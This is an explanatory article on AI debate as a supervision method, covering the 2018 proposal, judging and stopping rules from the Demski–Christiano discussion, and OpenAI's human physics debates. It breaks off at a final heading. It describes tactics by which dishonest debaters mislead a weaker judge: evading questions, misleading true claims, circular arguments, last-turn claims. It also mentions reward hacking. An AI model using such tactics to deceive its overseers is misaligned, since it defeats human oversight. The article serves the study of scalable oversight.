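# How judges decide AI debates, and when questioning should stop

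## What an AI debate is and what its judge must decide

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue against each other and a less knowledgeable or less capable judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The verdict serves as a training reward for the debaters, or as grounds for trusting one of their answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics and programming. Much depends on how the judge decides what should count as winning and how long the questioning should go on.

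The reason to try debate is that people cannot always check what an AI system gives them. Training with human feedback relies on a person to rate outputs, which works only if the person can tell good from bad. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that when a system is more capable than people, a person may be unable to tell even whether the system's own justification holds up. The problem starts well before systems are that capable. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices about data and models, most of them defensible, but it might also calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to catch this from the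 finished work. A second system of equal skill, rewarded for finding faults, has a better chance, and it needs to show the judge only the one bad step.

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking what happens as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks. She cannot demonstrate others, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, but she can recognise when they are done well. On still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for her to notice. An AI system could point out these flaws, but its criticism may itself be wrong, so somebody must be able to rebut it, and somebody must be able to answer the rebuttal. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a point she can judge.

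### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

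The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as Irving and colleagues' example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Unlike in a court case, nobody assigns the debaters a side, although later experiments usually assign sides so that somebody has to defend the wrong answer. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

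In the paper's worked example, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and now Bali looks impossible. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing more to say that could change the traveller's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

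The debate leaves out many arguments, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. All the possible points and counterpoints would form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one branch of it from root to tip. The judge can ignore the other branches if the debaters are skilled and want to win. Had Alice known a better objection than the passport, she would have used it, so her defeat on that branch is evidence that she would have lost on the others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) retells the story with a second branch, in which Alice complains that Bali is too hot, Bob answers that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob says that it is January. Alice loses on that branch too. If the debaters are poor at foreseeing which line of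 argument will win, the result on one branch is little evidence about the others.

Suppose Alice had said "Wait, no…Hawaii!" instead of bringing up the passport. Hawaii might well be the best of the three choices, but under the 2018 rules she would still lose, because she had committed to defending Alaska and Bali was a sufficient answer to it. If debaters could switch without penalty, they could drop each position just before it failed, and the judge would learn nothing from any single branch. Irving and colleagues admit that the rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they defend it for the end of training, when both debaters should already be opening with their best answers. Later versions of the game hold debaters to their statements more strictly by letting one debater question a saved copy of the other.

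To keep the debate on one branch, a debater also needs to show a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas in competitive debating a speaker loses marks for leaving any argument unanswered. This seems unfair to a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, which should survive the loss of one. The proposed remedy is for debaters to state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it. The proposal leaves it to experiments to establish whether human judges can handle arguments of this kind.

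### How far a limited judge can reach

The formal result in the 2018 proposal replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a program can answer the questions in the class that computer scientists call P. If one AI system hands it a proposed solution to check, it reaches the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to verify. An opponent takes it further. Alice makes a statement x, Bob makes a reply y, and the program H gives its verdict on the question q. Alice can force a win exactly when

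∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

in words, when there is some statement x that survives every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponential time to do so. The proof is short, since a textbook theorem already states that one can write any PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this kind. Alice plays the "there is" turns and Bob the "for all" turns.

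Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice claims that there are a certain number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a range far too large for the judge to go through. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and so on. After about a hundred rounds, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts.

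Alice and Bob, however, must know all those counts. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the assumption "too-strong". Without it the guarantee fails, because a liar may construct an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The theorem also idealises the judge as a fixed program that never loses track of the argument. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy. It suggests that above some threshold of competence in the judge, the debaters' abilities would limit what debate can settle, but it does not show that people are above that threshold.

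In theory, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives one construction in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks up only that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the step Bob means and three to check it. These debaters, too, have unlimited computing power.

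The only experiment in the 2018 proposal used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw a digit, committed to rival labels and took turns revealing pixels to a judge program. The judge was 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose six pixels, compared with 59.4% when six pixels were chosen at random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. The debaters could consult the judge program freely while planning their moves, and the game used no language, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

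### Winning, settling a point, and ending the debate

The judge in such a game has to decide who wins, whether the debaters have settled a particular point, and whether the debate may end. Descriptions of debate often treat these as one decision, and in the holiday example they nearly are. Bob's reply settles the point about the passport if the traveller accepts that two weeks is soon enough. But Alice might still object to the cost, so settling that point does not necessarily end the debate. Settling a point also does not always decide who wins. It does here because the trip to Bali depended on the passport, but the debaters might settle which island has the nicer beaches without deciding the winner.

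When a question is too hard to resolve within a debate, the judge can decide who won without learning the answer. Suppose strong players could keep a board game going for hundreds of moves, but the debate is limited to 100. Irving and colleagues would allow Alice to answer that nobody can resolve the game within the limit, and then to prove it by holding off defeat for 100 moves. If she succeeds, she wins the debate, but the value of the game remains unknown.

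Alice carries a burden in that example, meaning a duty that she must meet or else lose. Similarly, a shopper who wants a refund for a kettle has to produce the receipt, and the shop does not have to prove that she bought it elsewhere. In a debate, the duty may be to support a claim, answer a question or show a flaw. A debater who pleads ignorance must argue successfully that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise pleading ignorance would be a safe reply to everything. In the classic protocols, as Buhl and colleagues describe them, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so the burden is on the critic.

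A stopping rule says when questioning on a point, or the whole debate, ends. Under the 2018 rule, a debate ends when it reaches the limit on statements, or earlier if a debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's own certainty does not end the debate, because a later statement could still overturn it. In the holiday example, the traveller might have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned the passport, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about expedited service. A weakness of the rule is that a losing debater in a zero-sum game gives up nothing by continuing, so many debates would probably end at the limit on statements instead of by resignation.

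In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges chose when to end the debate, and this choice was separate from their verdict. In each round they stated how probable they thought each answer was, then decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round. In 33% of the cases where the judge got the answer wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. Another round might not have corrected all of these mistakes, but the debaters never had a chance to reply to the judge's final reasoning.

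### Training a model, advising a person, taking a vote

Researchers use the word "debate" for several activities, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

During training, the purpose of a debate is to produce a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Nobody had to read the exchange to learn the answer. Similarly, in the 2018 proposal, a trained system can state its answer without a debate.

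What the model learns this way depends on the equilibrium of the game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. When all drivers keep to the right, for example, no driver gains by moving to the left alone. Designers of debates want honesty on both sides to be an equilibrium, so that training pushes the model towards honesty and keeps it there. The judge can prevent this because, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* stresses, the debaters train only to win, and only the judge's opinion gives them a reason to be truthful. If the judge rewards arguments that confirm a prejudice, the debaters will learn to confirm it. A single wrong verdict does little harm in training, but a consistent error in the judging or stopping rule does much more, because the debaters learn to exploit it.

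When debate is used to advise a person, its purpose is to produce the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, then showed them a short AI debate and asked again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

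The same experiment included a consultancy, the usual comparison condition, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and has no opponent. Consultancy did not help judges, whose correct choices went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference well within chance. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which Michael and colleagues intended as a worst case of ordinary training with human feedback. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider such a baseline artificially weak and let their consultant defend its own answer. A reported advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends partly on how the consultant's answer is chosen.

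The 2023 scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues falls between training and advice. The debate still runs after training, but no person judges it, and the user trusts the first system's output unless the second points out a flaw.

"Multi-agent debate" is a different procedure, with no judge, no reward for defeating an opponent, and no burden of proof. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the standard version, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again over a number of rounds, and the majority answer stands. In the formal model of *Debate or Vote* (2025), each agent counts its neighbours' answers and updates its belief. The discussion may add little, since *Hear Both Sides* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Choi and colleagues that a majority vote alone can match the full procedure. That finding is a reason to doubt the value of the discussion rounds,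 but it doesn't directly show whether a judge can pick out the honest side of an argument.

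## Adding a long list of numbers: four rules a judge could follow

Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to reward the most useful true thing, but a judge following that instruction would still not know what to do with claims she cannot check. In July 2020 the alignment researcher Abram Demski raised this problem in an online discussion. In his example, two AI systems disagree about the total of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add two numbers but no more. Paul Christiano, who had co-written the 2018 proposal, and several other researchers replied, and the discussion produced four rules the judge might follow.

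Demski wanted a rule that would make truthful debating the equilibrium and would also give useful rewards before training reached that point, while both debaters still argue badly. He also wanted a person, perhaps with some coaching, to be able to follow the rule both early in training, when much of what she reads is wrong, and late, when most of it is right.

### Halving the list

The numbers 17, 9, 14, 10, 12, 8, 6 and 15 add up to 91. Alice claims the total is 92, and Bob claims it is 91. A judge could check this with seven additions, but we will assume the judge can't add up the whole list, as would be the case if it had a million entries.

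The debaters can halve the list as they halved the range when counting primes. Alice gives the subtotal of each half, Bob disputes a false one, and they repeat this on the disputed half until only two numbers are left.

| Numbers in dispute | True sum | Alice's claim | How Alice supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 91 | 92 | 50 + 42 |
| 12, 8, 6, 15 | 41 | 42 | 20 + 22 |
| 6, 15 | 21 | 22 | The judge adds the pair herself |

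The judge has done three additions, 50 + 42, 20 + 22, and 6 + 15, and found that Alice's figure for the last one is wrong. Longer lists need few extra steps. A list of 1,024 numbers takes nine splits to reach a pair, and a list of about a million takes 19.

At the end, the judge has checked only that 6 and 15 make 21. She can get from there to 91 if she also accepts Alice's figures of 50 and 20, which Bob did not challenge. The four rules differ mainly on whether she should accept them. The method also depends on Alice giving subtotals, so a rule has to give her a reason to do so.

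### Voting for the answer you believe

The simplest rule is for the judge to vote honestly, choosing the answer she thinks is more likely to be true after reading the debate. Demski regarded this as the ideal but thought it would train debaters poorly.

Early in training, both debaters are often wrong. Alice's mistake about 6 and 15 is then weak evidence for 91, because Bob's total may be just as unreliable as hers. The judge also has no reason to believe subtotals from an untrained system, so splitting the list wins a debater few extra votes, and the debater has little reason to learn how to do it. Demski compared this to school debating. If judges there voted for the side they agreed with, they would seldom reward good arguments, because even a good argument may not change their opinion on a familiar topic.

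A false statement may also have no bearing on the answer. Suppose Alice had given the correct total, 91, but said the halves came to 51 and 40. Both subtotals are wrong, and Bob can prove it, yet an honest judge should still prefer 91 to a rival total of 92.

Late in training, the difficulty depends on how far the judge trusts the debaters. If she does not trust them, she can rely only on the one pair of figures she has checked, which is too little to decide a debate about a long list. If she does trust them, she will expect the first speaker to be right, because the first speaker can take the best answer and leave the second to defend a worse one. Suppose the first speaker has the right total in 950 debates out of 1,000 but gets a subtotal wrong in 95 of those, has the wrong total in the other 50, and is exposed by the second speaker every time there is an error. When the judge sees the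 first speaker exposed, the odds are still 95 to 50 that the first speaker's total is right. An honest judge should therefore vote for the first speaker despite the false claim, so the first speaker loses nothing by making it. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he wanted to see an argument for it.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, defended honest voting. She saw the weak rewards of early training as a reason to give the system more data. It could start by learning from human debates, or observe people long enough to predict how a judge would rule. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of weak early rewards, but it does not help with a judge who trusts the first speaker too much. Kosoy had a different game in mind, in which each debater is assigned a side of a yes-or-no question. Demski agreed that his objections to honest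 voting are much weaker in that game, because the judge cannot tell in advance who is likely to be right.

### Penalising refuted claims and falsehoods

A judge can also set her own opinion aside and score the argument. Under one such rule, which Demski took from school debating, a statement counts as established if nobody refutes it and as wrong if somebody does, unless a further statement refutes the refutation. Demski dismissed this quickly because it rewards whoever speaks last. If Bob says that the second half of the list comes to 41 and Alice uses the final turn to say 42, the judge must accept her figure, and with it her total of 92. Early in training, the rule would favour a debater who contradicts everything over one who leaves some true statements unchallenged. By the end of training, both debaters would know this, and the order of speaking could decide the result. The rule has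 the merit of giving subtotals some weight, so Alice has a reason to state them, but she has no reason to make them true if Bob cannot reply.

Demski's next rule came from the holiday example in the 2018 proposal, in which Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii. He took this to suggest that the first debater to say something false should lose. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If neither debater says anything false, the judge votes honestly. Demski liked this rule at first because debaters would have to stay honest for longer and longer to win, but he changed his mind after writing a short mock debate.

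In the mock debate, the first speaker says the total is 92 without giving any support. The second says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie but refuses to say which figure is wrong. The judge can add 50 and 41, but this only shows that the second speaker's figures are consistent. She has no proof that either speaker has said anything false, so she falls back on an honest vote and chooses 92, because first speakers are usually right.

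The second speaker has followed the halving method fully and gained nothing. Each subtotal is another statement that might be false, whereas a bare total of 92 gives the opponent nothing small enough to check, so the first speaker's best strategy is to say as little as possible. This incentive would probably be stronger early in training, when a debater makes many mistakes as it tries to explain its answer, and it might learn to stop explaining before it had learned to explain well.

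### Christiano's rule

Christiano's rule depends on how much of the debate is left. When no time remains, the judge gives her best guess. When some time remains and neither debater challenges the other's statements, she assumes that each could have defended those statements in the time left. If one debater challenges a claim, both debaters spend the remaining time on it. If one debater justifies an answer and the other neither challenges that justification nor justifies its own answer, the first debater wins.

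Suppose Bob has said 50 and 41, with two rounds left. If Alice is silent, the judge assumes Bob could have defended both figures, and Bob wins. If she challenges the 41, he splits it into 20 and 21. If she then challenges the 21, the judge adds 6 and 15, and Bob wins again. Alice also loses if she offers subtotals for 92, because one of them will be false and Bob will challenge it. The rule therefore meets Demski's objection about silence. It also meets much of his objection about lies, since a debater who makes a false claim has to defend it for the rest of the debate.

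Demski suspected that this was the school-debating rule again. Here, though, an unchallenged claim counts for less as time runs out, and for nothing when no time is left. If Alice uses the last turn to say that the second half comes to 42, the judge doesn't count the claim unless she can check the figure herself. Christiano said that when no time is left, a judge should accept "X because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the step to X are all evident to her.

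Christiano gave the same answer to Demski's worry about circular arguments. Alice might say that the second half comes to 42 because the total is 92 and the first half is 50, and that the total is 92 because the halves come to 50 and 42. Every step is good arithmetic. Bob can point out a circle this small, but Demski thought that a dishonest debater could make the circle longer than the debate, or use a chain of reasons that never reaches a pair of numbers. Christiano replied that the judge would be very uncertain about the claim the debate ended on, which would make her uncertain about the original answer too. A circular argument would therefore lose to an honest argument that reached something she could check.

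This reply works only if the honest argument fits into the debate. With 1,024 numbers and time for three splits, the debaters will still disagree about a group of 128 when time runs out, and the judge will have to guess. Christiano accepted this. He wrote that it was "basically the open research question" what a judge may infer when two rival answers can both survive a debate of a given length. Arguments too large to check have since proved a serious obstacle, according to the summary of OpenAI's experiments read out on BlueDot Narrated.

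The rule also fits the start of training badly. Christiano granted that untrained debaters often cannot defend what they say, so the judge's assumption is false at that stage. He expected the problem to correct itself, because dishonest justifications may succeed at first, but once opponents learn to challenge them, debaters will need honest ones. This seems plausible for short lists, where a challenge soon reaches a pair of numbers. It is less certain for long ones, because a challenger must get every step right before the judge sees any benefit. Demski also disliked asking a judge to treat claims as honest when she knows many are not. Christiano thought that even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge.

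He thinks honest voting and his own rule should end up giving the same verdicts. If debate works, the better answer wins, and a judge who knows this will honestly believe the winner. But her belief would be a result of the debate working, so it could not be what makes it work. He also said that the exact wording had not been a bottleneck in practice. OpenAI told its judges to assume that both answers were reasonable. Its written rules, described in *Writeup*, let the last and narrowest round decide the whole debate, though a later revision sent the debaters back to the original question.

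### Who answers first, and what they answer

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) separates the parts of a debate that its designers can change from those they generally cannot, such as the possible states of the world and how likely each one is. Designers can change the order in which the debaters answer, and several of Demski's objections depend on that order.

If the debaters choose their answers freely and in turn, the first can give the correct answer, 91. Demski assumed that a tie would go to the first speaker, because otherwise both could give the same answer and have nothing to argue about. The second speaker then has to give a plausible wrong answer, and the judge learns to distrust second speakers. If the debaters answer at the same time, this bias disappears, but two copies of one model will often both say 91.

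Rohin Shah, another researcher who took part, proposed throwing out such cases and drawing new answers. If different answers are rare, the designers can draw them more often and weight the results to correct for it, or they can give the debaters a small reward for variety and reduce it as training goes on. Demski had worried that debaters can agree well before their shared answer is a good one, and that training might remove the randomness that new draws depend on. He later accepted that some version of Shah's proposal would probably work.

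Assigned answers avoid both problems. The question becomes "Is the total 92?", and one debater has to argue yes. This suits arithmetic, but Demski relayed Misha Yagudin's objection that few real questions are so simple. Often the most useful answer is "it depends" or "the question rests on a mistake", and a debater with an assigned side cannot say that. The debate may then turn into a dispute about what the question means.

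The debaters could also answer in turn, with the order hidden from the judge. Demski said this mostly solved his problem, provided the debaters could not reveal the order themselves. But Bob might argue that 92 looks like a number somebody would pick after seeing 91. If the debaters could examine each other's internal workings, one might even prove that the other had answered second.

To prevent this, Kosoy suggested dividing the work among four systems. Two write the answers. A coin toss makes one of these the proponent and the other the opponent, and both know which is which. The other two systems argue for the answers without knowing who has which role. The judge then gives the two answers probabilities p₁ and p₂. The systems that argue receive p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁. The proponent receives the probability of its own answer, and the opponent receives minus that probability, so the opponent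 gains when the judge doubts the proponent's answer.

Kosoy had already proposed the rewards p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁ for ordinary debates with two systems. If the judge gives Bob's answer of 91 a probability of 0.7 and Alice's answer of 92 a probability of 0.2, Bob receives 0.5 and Alice loses 0.5. If both say 91, both receive nothing. Kosoy saw no need for a tie-break, because the learning algorithm can keep searching for higher-scoring answers. She conceded that debaters who agree have no reason to look for faults in each other's answers. She also noticed that a judge used to good answers might give high probabilities without reading the arguments closely, even when the game treats both sides alike.

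Demski reported a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, warning that he might not do it justice, that drops the shared question. Alice might defend a total while Bob defends a claim about irrigation. Each also criticises the other's defence, and the judge decides who did better. The two sides are unlikely to give the same answer by accident, and neither sees the other's answer before giving its own. The drawback is that the system learns to defend claims rather than answer questions. To get an answer from it, the user would ask it to defend a statement such as "the best answer is the first one you mention in your defence of this claim".

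Demski thought this exposed a difficulty that is easy to miss in the usual game. One answer about irrigation may use fluid mechanics and another economics, and it can be hard to tell whether they disagree. Shah accepted that comparing answers is hard, but he thought a shared question still makes it easier. He is right about the sum, because the halving method relies on having two different totals for the same numbers.

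### Fixed and random endings

Under Christiano's rule, the debaters know how long the debate will last. Demski objected that a debater could then save an indefensible claim for the last turn, when nobody can reply. On the turn before, the debater could make a claim that takes two replies to refute, and so on back towards the beginning. He preferred to end the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every statement. If that chance is one in four, every statement has a three in four chance of getting a reply, however long the debate has lasted.

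Christiano answered the last-turn problem by saying that a judge should give little credit to a claim made when no time is left to defend it. Whether to end debates at random therefore depends on the judging rule, since a judge who tends to believe what she reads needs the random ending more than one who follows Christiano. A random ending also makes his rule harder to apply, because the judge no longer knows how long an unchallenged claim could have been defended. A debate about our eight numbers might stop before it reached 6 and 15.

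### Scoring every turn

Demski developed the random ending into a different game in a follow-up essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can settle a large question by breaking it into pieces small enough to judge, as with the halved list. Demski doubted that debate had to rely on that idea. He assumed instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has a defeater too.

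In Demski's game, the judge scores each turn as it comes, assuming that nobody will defeat it later. A debater earns one point for an apparently decisive reply, and the opponent loses two. A debater who then concedes loses no more points. In his example, a person has found $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second replies that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. Each has won one exchange and lost one, so both finish on minus one.

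The loss is larger than the gain so that a beaten debater will stop. Suppose the debater can win a point with a convincing lie, and the debate ends with probability p before the opponent can reply. If the debater lost one point when the lie was exposed, it would gain 1 − (1 − p) = p points on average by lying, which is always positive. With a loss of two points, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half. If p is one quarter, for example, the debater gains 0.25 points on average under the one-point loss and loses 0.5 under the two-point loss.

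The drawback is that the judge no longer takes subtotals on trust. For eight numbers, Alice could write out all seven additions, and Bob could point to a wrong one. But Demski did not claim that his game would find the total of a list too long to write out. He distinguished claims with no good immediate counterargument from claims that would survive a whole debate, and he thought training could establish the first kind of reliability much more easily. A designer could then freeze the trained debaters and use them to help the judge with harder questions.

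One commenter doubted that the judge could manage without trusting the debaters. If she cannot rely on smaller claims when she assesses larger ones, a question with a very large explanation might take an enormous number of debates to answer. The commenter wanted the judge to assume that one debater is honest. The judge would still not know which of two conflicting answers to believe, but she could accept an answer that neither debater challenged. Demski replied that he had claimed success only for problems with short explanations, and that this assumption is safe only if debaters are already honest.

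Shah objected to the scoring. A debater who exposes a lie earns one point but risks losing two to a false rebuttal, so it will speak up only if it thinks the chance of such a rebuttal is below one half. Otherwise the first speaker can lie and the second will concede. Vojtech Kovarik had already warned that debaters may stop pointing out flaws once one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss. Shah added that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski eventually admitted that he had little argument left for his scoring, because it would help only under such odd conditions. He still hoped, more modestly, that honest replies are easier to find during training.

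The two also disagreed about whether a debater must attack its opponent's argument. Shah had a short proof that an honest first speaker wins a debate of unlimited length if its argument breaks down into a finite number of checkable steps. Each challenge brings the debate closer to a step that the judge can verify. Demski pointed out that an opponent might not challenge any step. It could instead claim that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and the answer must be one less. Asked about 2 + 3, it could appeal to 2 + 4, and so on forever. If the first speaker demanded to know which of its own steps was wrong, the opponent could say that the mistake was too deep in the argument to find. Shah had been assuming rules that force each side to rebut the other, and Demski replied that the written rules did not require this. To fix the problem, Shah proposed that the debaters explore both arguments in parallel,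 which would double the work.

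## The OpenAI physics debates of 2019 and 2020

When Demski asked how a judge should decide a debate, Christiano referred him to rules he had already tested on people with three OpenAI colleagues, Elizabeth Barnes, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. The team spent the second half of 2019 running debates between human experts, and changed the rules whenever someone found a way to win with a wrong answer. *Writeup*, the team's account of this work, gives debaters and judges far more exact instructions than the 2018 proposal did.

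People played the judge and both debaters. The debaters stood in for AI systems, and both knew more physics than the judge. One defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and then melts into that same weight. The team looked for questions that no single argument could settle. A question about slinkies, the toy springs, caused trouble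 because videos showed what the spring did but nobody could find a convincing explanation. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team later added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and told the debaters what the wording meant without seeing the debate.

This work was closer to trial and error than to a controlled experiment. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing. The team first planned to show transcripts to many paid online workers and compare their accuracy with how accurate they were before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which could be right or wrong. It dropped this plan because debates among its own members exposed faults faster. Neither *Writeup* nor *Debate update*, a December 2020 account by Barnes and Christiano, gives the share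 of correct verdicts under the final rules. The debates are therefore good evidence that certain tricks work on judges, but much weaker evidence that the new rules stop those tricks.

The team did plan a harder test. In August 2020, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for outsiders who knew physics and were "very good at argumentation and deception" to defend wrong answers against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to read the last round. If the outsiders found no weakness, the team might recruit more of them or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Barnes was announcing a pilot, so she had no results to report. The team acknowledged that even a perfect record against human liars would not show that the rules could withstand a much more skilful AI system.

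The online workers who served as judges tended to rush, so the team began to screen them. It accepted people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement was meant to ensure that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

### Why free debate failed

In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. This format did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could talk to the debaters. For debate to work, the honest debater must be able to keep attention on the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or repeated the most convincing part of their case. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the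 water level would still stay the same if the density varied within the ice. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Judges found it hard to remember which questions were still unanswered.

Barnes explained to Filan that a more attentive judge would not have solved the problem. When two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which accusation to look into. The physicists can tell, so Barnes wanted rules that would let the debaters choose where to look and give them a reason to choose well.

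The team also noticed that debaters who set out an approach to the problem had an advantage. A dishonest debater could divide the problem misleadingly and then make only true claims. Honest debaters who spent their time attacking such an argument seemed to do worse than those who presented their own explanation. Under the new rules, the debaters therefore write at the same time, and each must build a case as well as attack the other's.

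### The rules of a round

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four smaller claims. The whole argument, including the position itself, must fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters in total. An objection may concern a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
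3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. If any challenged objections remain, the debaters start a new round about one of them. A depth limit sets how many times they can do this.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate has reached the depth limit, the judge decides whether the claim in the last round is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

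The team illustrated the rules with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob objects that there are eight. Alice argues in part that five of them are no larger than 10. Bob objects that there are only four, Alice challenges his objection, and the next round is about the primes up to 10. In that round, Alice claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10. Bob says there is only one, and that becomes the subject of the last round. The judge has to check only a few numbers. She may look back at earlier rounds to understand the last claim, but not to judge the debate as a whole.

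Because the last round decides everything, a debater who challenges an objection risks losing the whole debate over it. Bob might have the right total but a mistake in one of his supporting claims. He can avoid losing by conceding the objection to that claim, but only if he recognises that the objection is correct. The rules did not specify which challenged objection the debaters should pursue. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose, since a method that worked under that rule would probably also work under one more favourable to the honest debater.

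In 2020 the team changed what the judge compares in two ways. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, leaving the honest debater with no false claim to pursue. They added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round, so that the honest debater could start a new round about the misleading impression. They also had the judge decide which of two answers to a question is better, rather than whether a claim is true. A judge can still make that comparison when a claim is hard to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

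### Assuming that one debater is honest

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If a judge finds compelling evidence that Alice has lied, Bob must be the honest debater, so he wins. If Alice and Bob agree about a claim, the judge can accept it, because the honest debater would not have agreed to something false. The team thought judges would find it much easier to look for proof of a lie than to weigh two large arguments against each other.

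This instruction penalizes lying, whereas Demski could find no such penalty in honest voting. In the earlier example, 145 first speakers were exposed, and 95 of them had the right total. A judge who followed OpenAI's instruction would vote against all 145, rejecting the correct total 95 times. In those 95 debates both debaters have said something false, so the assumption does not hold. These rejections may be acceptable in training, where the verdict is meant to discourage lying, but the instruction would be bad advice for a person who wants to know the total.

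The team knew that the assumption would often be false. It argued that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, whatever she does when both debaters lie. This argument is about the end of training. The instruction also means that a transcript need not be convincing on its own. Barnes told Filan that a judge may not see for herself why an answer is correct, only that it follows if all the unchallenged answers are correct.

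### The iceberg and the saved copy

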